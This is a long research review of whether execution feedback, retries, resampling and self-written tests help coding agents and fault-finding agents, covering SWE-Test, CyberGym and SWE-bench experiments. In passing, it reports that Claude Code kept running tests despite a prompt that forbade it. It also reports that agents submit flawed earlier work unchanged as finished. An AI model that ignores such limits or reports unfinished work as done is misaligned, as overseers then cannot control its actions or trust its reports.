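A retry loop matters most on problems that the model rarely solves. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, collected 290 such cases from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, using three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In each case, all eight of the model's earlier attempts had failed the visible tests. The model then made four new attempts with each type of prompt, and İşcan counted a case as solved only if a single program passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

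| What the prompt added to the problem | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failing test results | 26 |
| Only an instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Failing test results without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic requirements | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Giving the model the failed program alone produced the worst results, as anchoring would predict. Every prompt that included the program also told the model to write a different solution, so İşcan later added the instruction-only prompt to check whether that instruction was causing the poor results. It probably wasn't, since the model solved almost as many cases with the instruction alone as with blind resampling. But the prompts with a program were also much longer, so İşcan treats anchoring as a likely but unproven explanation.

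In İşcan's experiment, real test results offset the harm of showing the model its failed program but did no better than blind resampling, while generic requirements of the same number and layout hardly helped. Verma, by contrast, found no benefit from test results. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. İşcan used only cases that were still unsolved after eight attempts, showed the model its best program so far, and quoted up to six failures. The finding is also fragile, since test results did slightly worse than generic requirements in a separate sample of 60 cases, though only four cases separated the two.

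Blind resampling and showing the model its program with the test results each solved 26 cases, but they had only six of those cases in common. When success is this rare, two runs of blind resampling would also solve many different cases, so the small overlap doesn't prove that feedback can solve problems that resampling can't.

İşcan found that feedback solved ten more cases than blind resampling when the model's best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, but eight fewer when that program had passed none. This would make sense if editing works better for a nearly correct program and starting afresh works better for one that is far from correct. But İşcan noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and a later test on 69 promising cases gave it only weak support, with feedback solving six more cases than blind resampling and one more than a placebo.

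A follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 resistant problems. The model solved 12 with a placebo that had the form of error feedback but no useful content, 10 with real error information, 8 with error information from a different problem, and 7 with blind resampling. İşcan also trained small add-ons to the model's weights to put the information into the model itself. The model solved 8 problems with an add-on trained on real errors, 8 with no add-on, and 10 with one trained on errors matched to the wrong problems.

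Only six to eight problems separated the methods in each main comparison, and the count used only visible tests, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. Still, blind resampling came last among the prompts, so its advantage doesn't hold everywhere, even for very small models. The placebo result also shows that a comparison with blind resampling can't by itself prove that a model used the content of its feedback, because any new text in the prompt may change the answers.

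### Does the penalty persist in larger models?

These experiments provide little direct evidence about the agents that companies now use to analyse software. A short function is quick to rewrite, so a model loses little by starting again. An agent that has spent an hour learning how a program reads its files would lose much more, which is why DrillAgent, for example, saves the inputs that came close to the fault. The largest model Verma and İşcan tested had 7 billion parameters, and the penalty had already shrunk at that size. Studies of these agents still need to control for extra attempts, because stronger models also benefit from them.

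Arimbur compared repair (one attempt and up to four corrections) with resampling (five independent samples) in four somewhat larger models on HumanEval.

| Model | Solved by repair (%) | Solved by resampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 |

Resampling did better than repair with the smallest model, and repair did better or tied with the others. This trend agrees with Verma's and the trace study's, but the differences are small. With the 70-billion-parameter model, repair led by 2.4 points, or four problems. When Arimbur ran the same repair procedure twice with that model, the two runs differed by 3.1 points after two corrections, which is more than repair's lead. Repair also ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with that of randomness.

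Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling, reporting 112,000 against 231,000 for the largest model. But the resampling total appears to include all five samples for every problem, even when the first one was correct. A loop that stopped at the first success would have needed roughly 220 to 280 samples instead of 820, or about 60,000 to 80,000 tokens. By that estimate, resampling would have used fewer tokens than repair, as it did for Verma.

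Repair made a much larger difference in *The Art of Repair*, by Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025). They gave models ten attempts at each of 217 bugs from real Java projects, and counted a bug as fixed if any patch passed the tests. Llama 3.1 8B fixed 28 bugs when it produced all ten patches at once. It fixed 74 when it produced two patches at a time over five rounds, with a failing test or compiler error as feedback between rounds.

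However, the control in that experiment was weaker than blind resampling. The model produced its ten patches by beam search, which looks for the most likely outputs and involves no randomness. The patches can be very similar, and those after the fifth almost never fixed a bug that the earlier ones had missed. Ten random samples might have done better. Extra rounds also hurt some models that had been fine-tuned for program repair. One version of DeepSeek-Coder fixed 97 bugs with ten patches at once and 63 over five rounds.

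### Continuing from unfinished work

More recent agents still have trouble with flawed work. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected programs that an earlier agent had submitted as finished although they failed hidden tests. They gave each program to another agent with the original request, without mentioning the failure. They also had the same agents attempt the same tasks from scratch. The table gives the results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks in real projects.

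| Model | Solved from scratch (%) | Solved from flawed work (%) | Failed runs from flawed work that left the same tests failing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 76.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 58.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 72.0 |

Most of the flawed programs were nearly right, and the median one passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Agents starting from scratch passed 73–88% of the tests that the flawed programs failed, but agents starting from those programs passed only 14–48%. Every agent inspected the earlier changes, and none discarded them to start over, although they were free to. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. When it started from scratch, it had passed all 11 of the hidden tests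 that the flawed program failed.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents took the earlier work as defining what remained to be done. It resembles anchoring, but the experiment differs from a feedback loop because the flawed work came from a different model and nobody told the agent that the work had failed. Some of the loss therefore comes from not noticing the error, which a failing run would have revealed. But in 11 of the 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect, tried to repair it, and still failed.

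A scaffold can also keep unfinished work without forcing the next attempt to build on it. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a 2026 paper on agents that fix reported software bugs, describes a system that monitors an agent's run for signs of failure. When it raises an alarm, a new attempt begins without the old conversation, and the scaffold offers the earlier code changes as an optional, unverified patch. With Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, this raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting after the same alarms without the patch gave 66.8%, so nearly all the gain came from the earlier work. In SWE-Residual, by contrast, the changes were already in place and presented as part of the project, which may be why the agents trusted them too much.

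The scaffold also has to decide when to restart. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports on rules for stopping coding agents early in four settings. A learned rule did better than a matched policy of random restarts, but it was barely better than chance at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. It may have learned to recognise hard tasks rather than attempts that were going badly. That would help a scaffold divide its compute among tasks, but not decide whether to revise a particular failed attempt.

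## The same tasks with and without feedback

The retry experiments mostly used short Python functions and small models. To measure what feedback adds when agents analyse real C and C++ programs, Shi and colleagues gave the same agents the same tasks twice, once returning the result of each run and once withholding it. They used SWE-Test, a benchmark in which the agent has to make a program take a chosen branch.

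### Sixty branches and a score from 0 to 2

In each task, the model is given one branch in the source code and has to find an input that makes the program take it. In `days_for`, the branch could be the false side of the check-digit comparison, which the program takes only if the ninth digit is right. Coverage shows whether an input succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on a list of known faults, which is always incomplete. But taking a branch is easier than triggering a fault, and even the harmless date 202405014 would pass this task.

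Shi and colleagues found the branches by running the fuzzer AFL++ on each program. Whenever it reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, they saved the branch's location, the chain of function calls and the input. The agent never sees the saved input, which proves that the branch is reachable. The 60 tasks cover 16 programs, including PHP, OpenSSL and curl.

In the open-loop version, the agent gets the source code and the location of the branch, and writes one input to a file. In the feedback version, it can also submit a candidate input to a verifier, get a score, and try again. Both versions allow 24 hours per task.

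| Score | What the run did | Example from the calendar program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shared nothing with the saved input's path | none, since every run starts in `main` |
| Between 0 and 1 | Followed part of that path but never reached the function | a file that `parse_event` rejected |
| 1 | Reached the function but didn't take the branch | 202413010 |
| 2 | Took the branch | 202413013 |

The score rises gradually as a run gets closer to the function, then jumps from 1 to 2. All nine wrong check digits would score 1, so the agent would not learn which digit the program expected.

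### Most of the gain comes at the branch

Seven models completed all 60 tasks in both versions with Claude Code as the scaffold. The pass rate is the share of attempts that reached the function and then took the branch.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the function | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Took the branch, having reached the function | 30.8% | 48.4% |
| Passed | 19.3% | 36.4% |

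If feedback had only helped more attempts reach the function, the pass rate would have been 0.752 × 0.308, or 23.2%, a gain of 3.9 points. If it had only helped the attempts that reached the function satisfy the branch condition, the rate would have been 0.626 × 0.484, or 30.3%, a gain of 11.0 points. The remaining 2.2 points come from the two improvements together, because more attempts reached the function and each of those was more likely to pass. Satisfying the branch condition therefore accounts for 64% to 77% of the 17.1-point gain, depending on how one assigns those 2.2 points.

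This is surprising, because the verifier's feedback is most detailed before an input reaches the function and only a yes or no afterward. One likely reason is that an agent without a verifier doesn't know when to continue. In the logs that Shi and colleagues read, some open-loop agents reached the right function, missed the branch and stopped. A score of 1 would have shown them that they weren't finished. The verifier also lets an agent keep guessing, which is enough when a condition has few possible values, as a check digit does. Shi and colleagues recommend feedback that identifies which part of a condition an input still fails, and their results suggest this would help most where the current score is least informative.

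### How much each model gained

| Model | Passed without feedback (of 60) | Passed with feedback (of 60) | Reached the function without feedback | Reached the function with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 | 33 | 47 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 25 | 37 | 50 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 21 | 42 | 31 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9 | 18 | 42 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 21 | 31 | 48 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 41 |
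| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 14 | 30 | 49 |

All seven models did better with feedback. If feedback made no difference and each model were equally likely to do better or worse, this would happen about once in 128 times. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model, gained least, going from 50% to 55%. That is a gain of three tasks, and two identical runs could easily differ by that much because each model had only one attempt per task. GLM-5.1 gained 21.7 points, far too many to be luck, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 gained 26.7 each.

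Kimi-K3 reached the function 11 fewer times with feedback but passed six more tasks. Shi and colleagues don't explain why. Without Kimi-K3, the gain due only to reaching the function more often rises from 3.9 points to 5.3, and the gain due only to satisfying the condition more often stays at about 10.

The choice of scaffold changed the results at least as much as feedback did. Qwen3.7-Max ran in four of them.

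| Scaffold for Qwen3.7-Max | Passed without feedback (%) | Passed with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen Coder, from the model's developer | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Codex | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold | 1.7 | 0.0 |

In Codex and Terminus 2, the model passed one or two tasks at most, so its small losses with feedback mean little. The verifier was available in all four harnesses, but the model could use the verifier's scores to find a passing input in only two of them. Of the five models run in Terminus 2, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained much from feedback, rising from 2.0% to 20.7%.

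Querying the verifier more often didn't help by itself. Kimi-K2.6 queried it a median of 25.5 times per task in Terminus 2 and passed 3.7% of the tasks. In Kimi Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer, it queried the verifier four times and passed 16.7%. Shi and colleagues exclude attempts that produced no score, so some of the percentages for these scaffolds are based on fewer than 60 tasks.

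More reasoning can replace some of the feedback. Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works through a problem before it acts. Without feedback, it passed 6.7% of the tasks at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high. With feedback, it passed 25.0%, 28.3% and 38.3% at the same three levels. High effort without feedback came within seven percentage points of low effort with feedback. With feedback, high effort didn't help the model reach more functions, so all its extra passes came from satisfying more branch conditions.

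The kind of program also matters. On tasks from an SQL parser, 82% of the attempts with feedback never reached the function. On tasks from HarfBuzz, a text-shaping library, 16% failed that way and 77% reached the function but missed the branch. An SQL query has to be valid before a program does much with it, which may be why so many of the SQL attempts failed early. Several other programs probably contributed one task each, since their percentages are multiples of one-seventh, so the 100% pass rate on the audio library Vorbis may come from a single easy branch.

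### Were the open-loop agents really working without feedback?

The comparison assumes that an agent without the verifier can't observe what its input does. Shi and colleagues withheld the verifier, but they don't say that they stopped agents from compiling and running the program. The agents had the source code, network access and 24 hours. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw agents on the *CyberGym* benchmark build the program from the instructions in its code and test it themselves.

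An agent that compiled a SWE-Test program with coverage could check every condition, which is more than the verifier offers. If some open-loop agents did this, the 19.3% already reflects some feedback, and the true effect of feedback is larger than 17.1 points. Such checks would also help explain why Qwen3.8-Max, the model most likely to compile the program successfully, gained so little from the verifier. The agents that stopped after a near miss evidently didn't check their inputs this way. A count of open-loop agents that ran the program would settle whether this happened.

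The verifier measures progress by comparing each run with the path of the saved input, so it needs a solution before the search begins. An analyst with a newly suspected fault has no such path. DrillAgent's coverage summary has a similar advantage because it relies on a chain of calls from a real crash, but that chain is available whenever somebody has reported a crash. The verifier's comparison can also mislead an agent that has found another route to the branch, because the agent's score may stay low until it gets there.

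A fuzzer has already reached every SWE-Test branch, so an agent never has to conclude that its target is unreachable. The benchmark therefore measures how well feedback helps an agent correct an input, but not how well it helps an agent drop a false claim.

The comparison also doesn't control for extra attempts. An agent with the verifier can test many candidates, while an agent without it submits a single guess, so some of the 17.1 points probably come from the chance to guess again, as in the retry experiments.

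All seven models come from Chinese developers, so the results leave out the strongest American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, performs at the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on a combined index of security tests. If stronger models gain less from a verifier, as Qwen3.8-Max did, the average gain could be smaller for the leading models.

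### Twelve hours without a target

SWE-Test's third version, the Online Arena, gives the agent no branch to aim for. It runs for 12 hours on each of 11 programs with a tool that lists the branches still uncovered, and it has to raise coverage and look for bugs. Each agent starts with the inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, so the easy branches are already covered. The reward for each kind of coverage is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes:

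reward = (final − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

If the fuzzer had covered 60% of the lines and the agent raised this to 70%, the reward for line coverage would be 0.25. The total reward is the mean of the rewards for function, line, branch and region coverage.

Across five models, Shi and colleagues confirmed 18 finds by hand, which came to 13 distinct bugs in six programs after removing duplicates. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the highest mean reward, 0.31, and found the most bugs, seven. Qwen3.7-Max had the lowest mean reward, 0.25, and found none.

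Within a single program, however, coverage was a poor guide to bugs. On CPython, the standard version of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro closed a third of the gap and found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview closed 22% and found two. Shi and colleagues also give no results for a fuzzer that ran for another 12 hours or for agents without the coverage tool, so their results don't show how much the feedback contributed to the 13 bugs the agents found.

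### CyberGym, where every agent gets feedback

Most published scores for finding faults with language models come from CyberGym, which has no version without feedback. It contains 1,507 faults from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz and disclosed between 2017 and April 2025. In the main setting, Level 1, the agent gets the source code before the repair and a description of the fault that GPT-4.1 wrote from the developer's commit message. The median description is 24 words long, and the median project has about 387,000 lines of code. The agent submits an input to a script, sees the exit code and the program's output, and revises the input.

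The other levels differ in how much information they give the agent. Level 0 gives no description, Level 2 adds the chain of calls from a real crash, and Level 3 also adds the fix. GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks at Level 0, 9.4% at Level 1, 13.1% at Level 2 and 17.1% at Level 3.

The final check runs the input on both the old and the repaired version, but the script runs only the old one, so the agent learns whether its input caused a crash but not whether it was the right crash. Ding and Wu (2026) measured the effect of this in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, giving it one attempt of up to four hours at every task, then compared each crash with the one originally reported.

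| Result of the final input | Tasks (of 1,507) |
|---|---|
| Passed, and triggered the reported fault | 1,187 |
| Passed, but triggered a different fault | 89 |
| Passed, with too little evidence to tell | 10 |
| Crashed both versions | 149 |
| Caused no crash in the old version, or missing | 72 |

The model passed 85.3% of the tasks, or 78.8% if the input has to trigger the reported fault. Of the inputs that crashed both versions, 124 triggered a different fault. Counting the passing inputs that did the same, the model triggered the wrong fault in 213 tasks, about three times the 72 in which it caused no crash. In one HarfBuzz task, the reported fault concerned one kind of font table, but the model's input triggered a fault in the code for another. It passed because the repaired version happened to include a separate fix for that code.

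The descriptions cause some of these mistakes. Ding and Wu judged 22.4% of the tasks to have inconsistent materials, and in 110 tasks the description and the repair both concern a different fault from the one in the crash report. On those 110 tasks, 40% of the passing inputs triggered a different fault, compared with 3.7% where the materials seemed consistent. A language model made many of these judgements about crashes, and nobody has validated them independently, so the exact counts could change.

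A rejected input can also be correct. Ding and Wu found 217 tasks in which the repaired version still contains some or all of the original fault. In their run, 20 inputs triggered the reported fault but were rejected because they also crashed the repaired version.

### Current scores

When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks. By August 2026, the leading entries solved more than 90%. TrendAI, the security company in first place, listed these leaderboard entries that month.

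| System | Builder | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0 |
| Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2 |
| Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2 |
| MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8 |

Ding and Wu's 85.3% fits well with this list. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites 84.5% for the same model and scaffold.

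Entries are hard to compare precisely. According to the benchmark's website, by Wang and colleagues, an entry can use several attempts per task, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The leaderboard has a column for the number of attempts, but TrendAI's list omits it. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that the gap between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than ability, partly because of the mismatches that Ding and Wu counted.

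Models could also score higher because they remember the faults, which are public. Wang and colleagues tested four early models and found no significant difference in scores between faults disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They had no reason to expect the same result for models trained since the benchmark became popular, and the newest fault in the set is more than a year and a half old.

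### Better models or better loops?

At first, the choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenHands, and the models scored between 0.1% and 17.9%. GPT-4.1 scored between 7.2% and 9.4% in four scaffolds. But the scaffolds solved different tasks, and their combined solutions covered 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best individual score.

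Better loops have since produced large gains with a fixed model. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports that the company's own agent design reached about 53%, when other evaluations had reached at most about 28%. Anthropic then reported 50% for its new Opus 4.5, so one model release nearly closed the gap. Fudan's Whitzard used only DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a small and cheap model, and spent less than 5,000 yuan (about $700) on all 1,507 tasks. It scored 91.2%, which 江 (2026), in *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*, describes as 14.5% above DeepSeek's own result. That result would be about 77% if the 14.5% means percentage points, or 80% if it means a relative increase. Whitzard rules out hypotheses using what each run reached and the state of the program at the time.

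The leading entry can't show the effect of each cause separately, because TrendAI changed both. According to a company press release, *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), AESIR combines seven models from four providers.

*Mastermind* offers a cleaner test, since every condition used GPT-5.5 on the same 200 CyberGym tasks. In one attempt of up to 15 minutes, the model solved 23.5% of the tasks. With eight independent attempts, at least one succeeded on 63.0%. When each new attempt received a record of what the earlier ones had tried, the rate was 77.0%, and adding a trained planning model raised it to 84.5%. Of the 53.5-point gain from one attempt to the loop with a record, 39.5 points came from trying again and 14.0 from the feedback between attempts. Each attempt already included feedback from its own runs. The loop used 753 attempts, compared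 with 1,600 for independent sampling, but the 1,600 includes all eight attempts on every task, even after one had succeeded. Stopping at the first success would have cut that number to between 797 and 1,271.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a harder successor in which agents also have to find the fault and repair it, reports a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 solved 5 to 7 points more of the tasks they had failed when given feedback from a failed run in an otherwise empty context. The paper attributes the gain to the content of the feedback, because the models nearly always failed the same tasks again without it. In Mastermind, however, repeated attempts without feedback solved most of the tasks that the first had missed. The 15-minute limit may explain the difference, since a model can fail a task in a short attempt that it would usually solve with more time.

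Removing feedback altogether can reduce performance more. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents whose success rate on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, fell from 59.1% to 17.5% when they could no longer execute anything. The other agents in that system depend on execution results, so part of the drop comes from removing a component the system was designed to have.

SWE-Test makes it possible to compare successive models from one developer, with and without the verifier, in the same scaffold.

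| Older and newer model | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 to Kimi-K3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

In all three pairs, the newer model improved on the older one by more without the verifier than with it. Much of the recent progress therefore doesn't depend on someone supplying better feedback. It may still depend on feedback the models get themselves, if newer models have become better at compiling the program and testing their own inputs.

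## Running tests while repairing a program

In SWE-Test, coverage determined whether an input had worked, so the verdict didn't depend on the agent's judgement. An agent repairing a program often has to supply the oracle as well. To check that its change fixes the fault, it runs some of the project's existing tests or writes new ones. If it chooses or writes the tests badly, a wrong repair can pass or a correct one can fail.

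Coding agents commonly work in a loop of generating a change, testing it and repairing it. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and identified this as one of five basic loops that their designers combine. Most measurements of how much this loop helps use SWE-bench, which turns bug reports from open-source Python projects into tasks. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and changes the code. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen.

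### Three thousand repairs with and without execution

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, first examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, with averages ranging from 2.0 to 18.7 across combinations of agent and model. Tests passed more often near the end of an attempt than near the start. With OpenHands and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents understand the bug better as they go on. But part of the rise is probably due to agents reproducing the bug before repairing it, when they expect the test to fail.

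These records can't show how the agents would have done without the tests, so Lin and colleagues ran an experiment. They gave three agents the first 100 tasks from each of two SWE-bench subsets, Lite and Verified. Each agent attempted every task at five levels of access to execution, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

- With execution banned, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the libraries that the project needs were missing.
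- With a budget of one point or three points, a test run cost one point and a Python script 0.3, by the agent's own count.
- With a cost reminder, the agent could run anything, but the prompt told it to keep the cost in mind.
- With unrestricted access, the prompt set no limit.

The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Banned | One point | Three points | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
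|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

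On Lite, Claude Code solved 63 tasks without execution and 64 with it. Without execution, it used 56% fewer tokens and took about half as long. On Verified, it solved three fewer tasks without execution and used 62% fewer tokens. Codex's token use fell by only 13.5% on Lite and 0.9% on Verified, because it used so many tokens for other things that test output was a small share of the total.

OpenCode, an open-source agent running a much weaker model, did best with a budget of one point. With unlimited runs, test output crowded the model's 65,000-token context window, and OpenCode changed the code in only 50 of the 100 Lite tasks, compared with 74 on the one-point budget.

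Across the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, there were 21 tasks that an agent solved only with unrestricted execution and 16 that it solved only under the ban, a net gain from execution of 5 tasks in 400, or 1.25 percentage points. None of the six rows shows a statistically significant difference, but 100 tasks can easily be too few to detect a small one. Lin and colleagues could confirm that the two settings were equivalent to within five points in only one row, Codex on Verified. A rough calculation from the 21 and 16 tasks suggests that the true effect of execution is between a loss of about two points and a gain of about four.

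### Why so few runs changed the outcome

Running a program can help an agent find the faulty code, but these agents mostly found it by reading. When Claude Code or Codex solved a task both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the right files in over 95% of cases in either setting, as expected, since a successful repair almost always has to change the right file. The tasks that an agent failed in both settings are more informative. In those, the share was 84% to 91%, and execution made almost no difference to it. In the tasks it solved, Claude Code made 164 runs before its first edit, and only 80 returned anything that pointed towards the bug. The others stopped on setup errors or printed general messages.

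A test run can also reveal that an edit is wrong. But in 54% to 66% of their attempts, the commercial agents edited the code once and did not revise it. Among the tasks they failed in both settings, the agent's own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex.

These two percentages need some care because they are based on 84 and 55 failed tasks, while the paper's main count gives 58 and 48. The criterion is also lenient, since it counts a single passing run at any time after the first edit, even if the test had little to do with the bug. Still, the pattern is easy to explain. An agent that has misread the bug report will tend to write a test that matches its misreading, and its wrong repair will pass that test.

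Claude Code's results on Verified give no sign that execution helps more with complicated bugs. Where the developers' repair changed the code in one place, Claude Code solved 45 of 62 tasks without execution and 49 with it. Where the repair changed four or more places, it solved 6 of 13 without execution and 3 with it, though 13 tasks are too few to prove that execution hurts on such bugs.

### How far the result extends

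Despite the ban in its prompt, Claude Code attempted nearly 0.8 test runs per task, and about half of them returned a usable pass or fail. With unrestricted access, it got about five such results per task. Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified tasks with software that blocked the test commands, and Claude Code then solved 63 tasks instead of 67. That gap is one task larger than under the prompt-based ban.

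Memory is harder to rule out. The tasks come from popular projects such as Django and Flask, whose past repairs are public, and a model that remembers a repair has less need to test it. Lin and colleagues compared the repairs from the two settings and found identical ones in 24% of Claude Code's tasks and 1% of Codex's, so the models weren't simply reproducing memorized text. But a model can remember the idea of a repair and write it differently each time. Lin and colleagues also point out that OpenCode's model learned from data collected before SWE-bench Verified appeared. The model may still have seen the repairs, because the benchmark consists of bugs that developers had already fixed in public. OpenCode also solved so few tasks that its results are weak evidence about stronger agents.

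Research on security repairs suggests that models rely partly on memory of the developers' own repairs. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models' repairs of 300 known faults in C and C++ programs with the developers' repairs. The two closely resembled each other in 11% of cases when a model saw only the faulty code and its immediate surroundings, and in 25% when an agent could explore the whole project. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the original repair. But it should also help an agent write a correct one, and there are few correct ways to add a missing bounds check, so some of the resemblance probably has nothing to do with memory.

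SWE-bench's grader is also an imperfect check on whether a repair is correct. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 29.6% of the SWE-bench repairs that passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' repair. It also cites a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues of "lucky passes", chaotic attempts that end with a passing score. Rombaut mentions a 2026 finding that overly detailed bug reports inflate success rates. A detailed report leaves less to learn from running the program, and a lenient grader can give a careful repair and a careless one the same score. Both would make execution look less useful than it is on ordinary bugs.

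Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to bugs of this kind and expect execution to matter more for performance problems and some security faults. Execution clearly matters when an agent has to find an input that reaches a particular place in the code, as in SWE-Test.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, asked the narrower question of whether writing new test files helps an agent. They used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and a minimal scaffold that left testing up to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

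Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers then changed the prompt and compared each model's behavior under the original and changed prompts. They asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before (of 500) | Solved after (of 500) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
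| Gemini 3 Pro | write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

The largest change, 13 tasks, amounts to 2.6 points, and none of the changes is statistically significant. New tests could still be useful, since Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 points and both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer tasks. The instruction also removed only one source of feedback, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests and short commands. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks both times, but it solved 27 tasks only the first time and 27 others only the second, which gives an idea of how much two attempts by the same model can differ.

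Chen, Peng and colleagues also found that the test files Claude Opus 4.5 wrote contained about 20 statements per task that print a value and about 5 that check one. Much of the apparent testing is therefore closer to reading a trace, and the agent has to judge the printed values itself.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, varied the tools available to Claude Code and Codex, and pass rates changed by less than three points. Every tool set let the agent run code, so the study compares ways of executing code and doesn't measure how the agents perform without it.

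### When the expected answer is wrong

Suppose an agent has corrected `days_for` to handle leap years and then writes a test for February 1900. Years divisible by 4 are usually leap years, but century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so February 1900 had 28 days. If the agent overlooks this exception, it will write a test that requires 29. The correct program will fail this test, and if the agent assumes the test is right, it will break the program to make the test pass.

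*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in models that are now old. Each model wrote a short Python program and ten tests from the same description, ran the program on the tests, and revised it if any failed. In a second version, the models used the benchmark's correct tests instead. The table shows the results on HumanEval after up to two revisions, when the models were given full details of each failure.

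| Model | First program correct (%) | After revising with correct tests (%) | After revising with its own tests (%) | Its test sets with no wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 97.6 | 87.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 84.8 | 73.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 44.5 |

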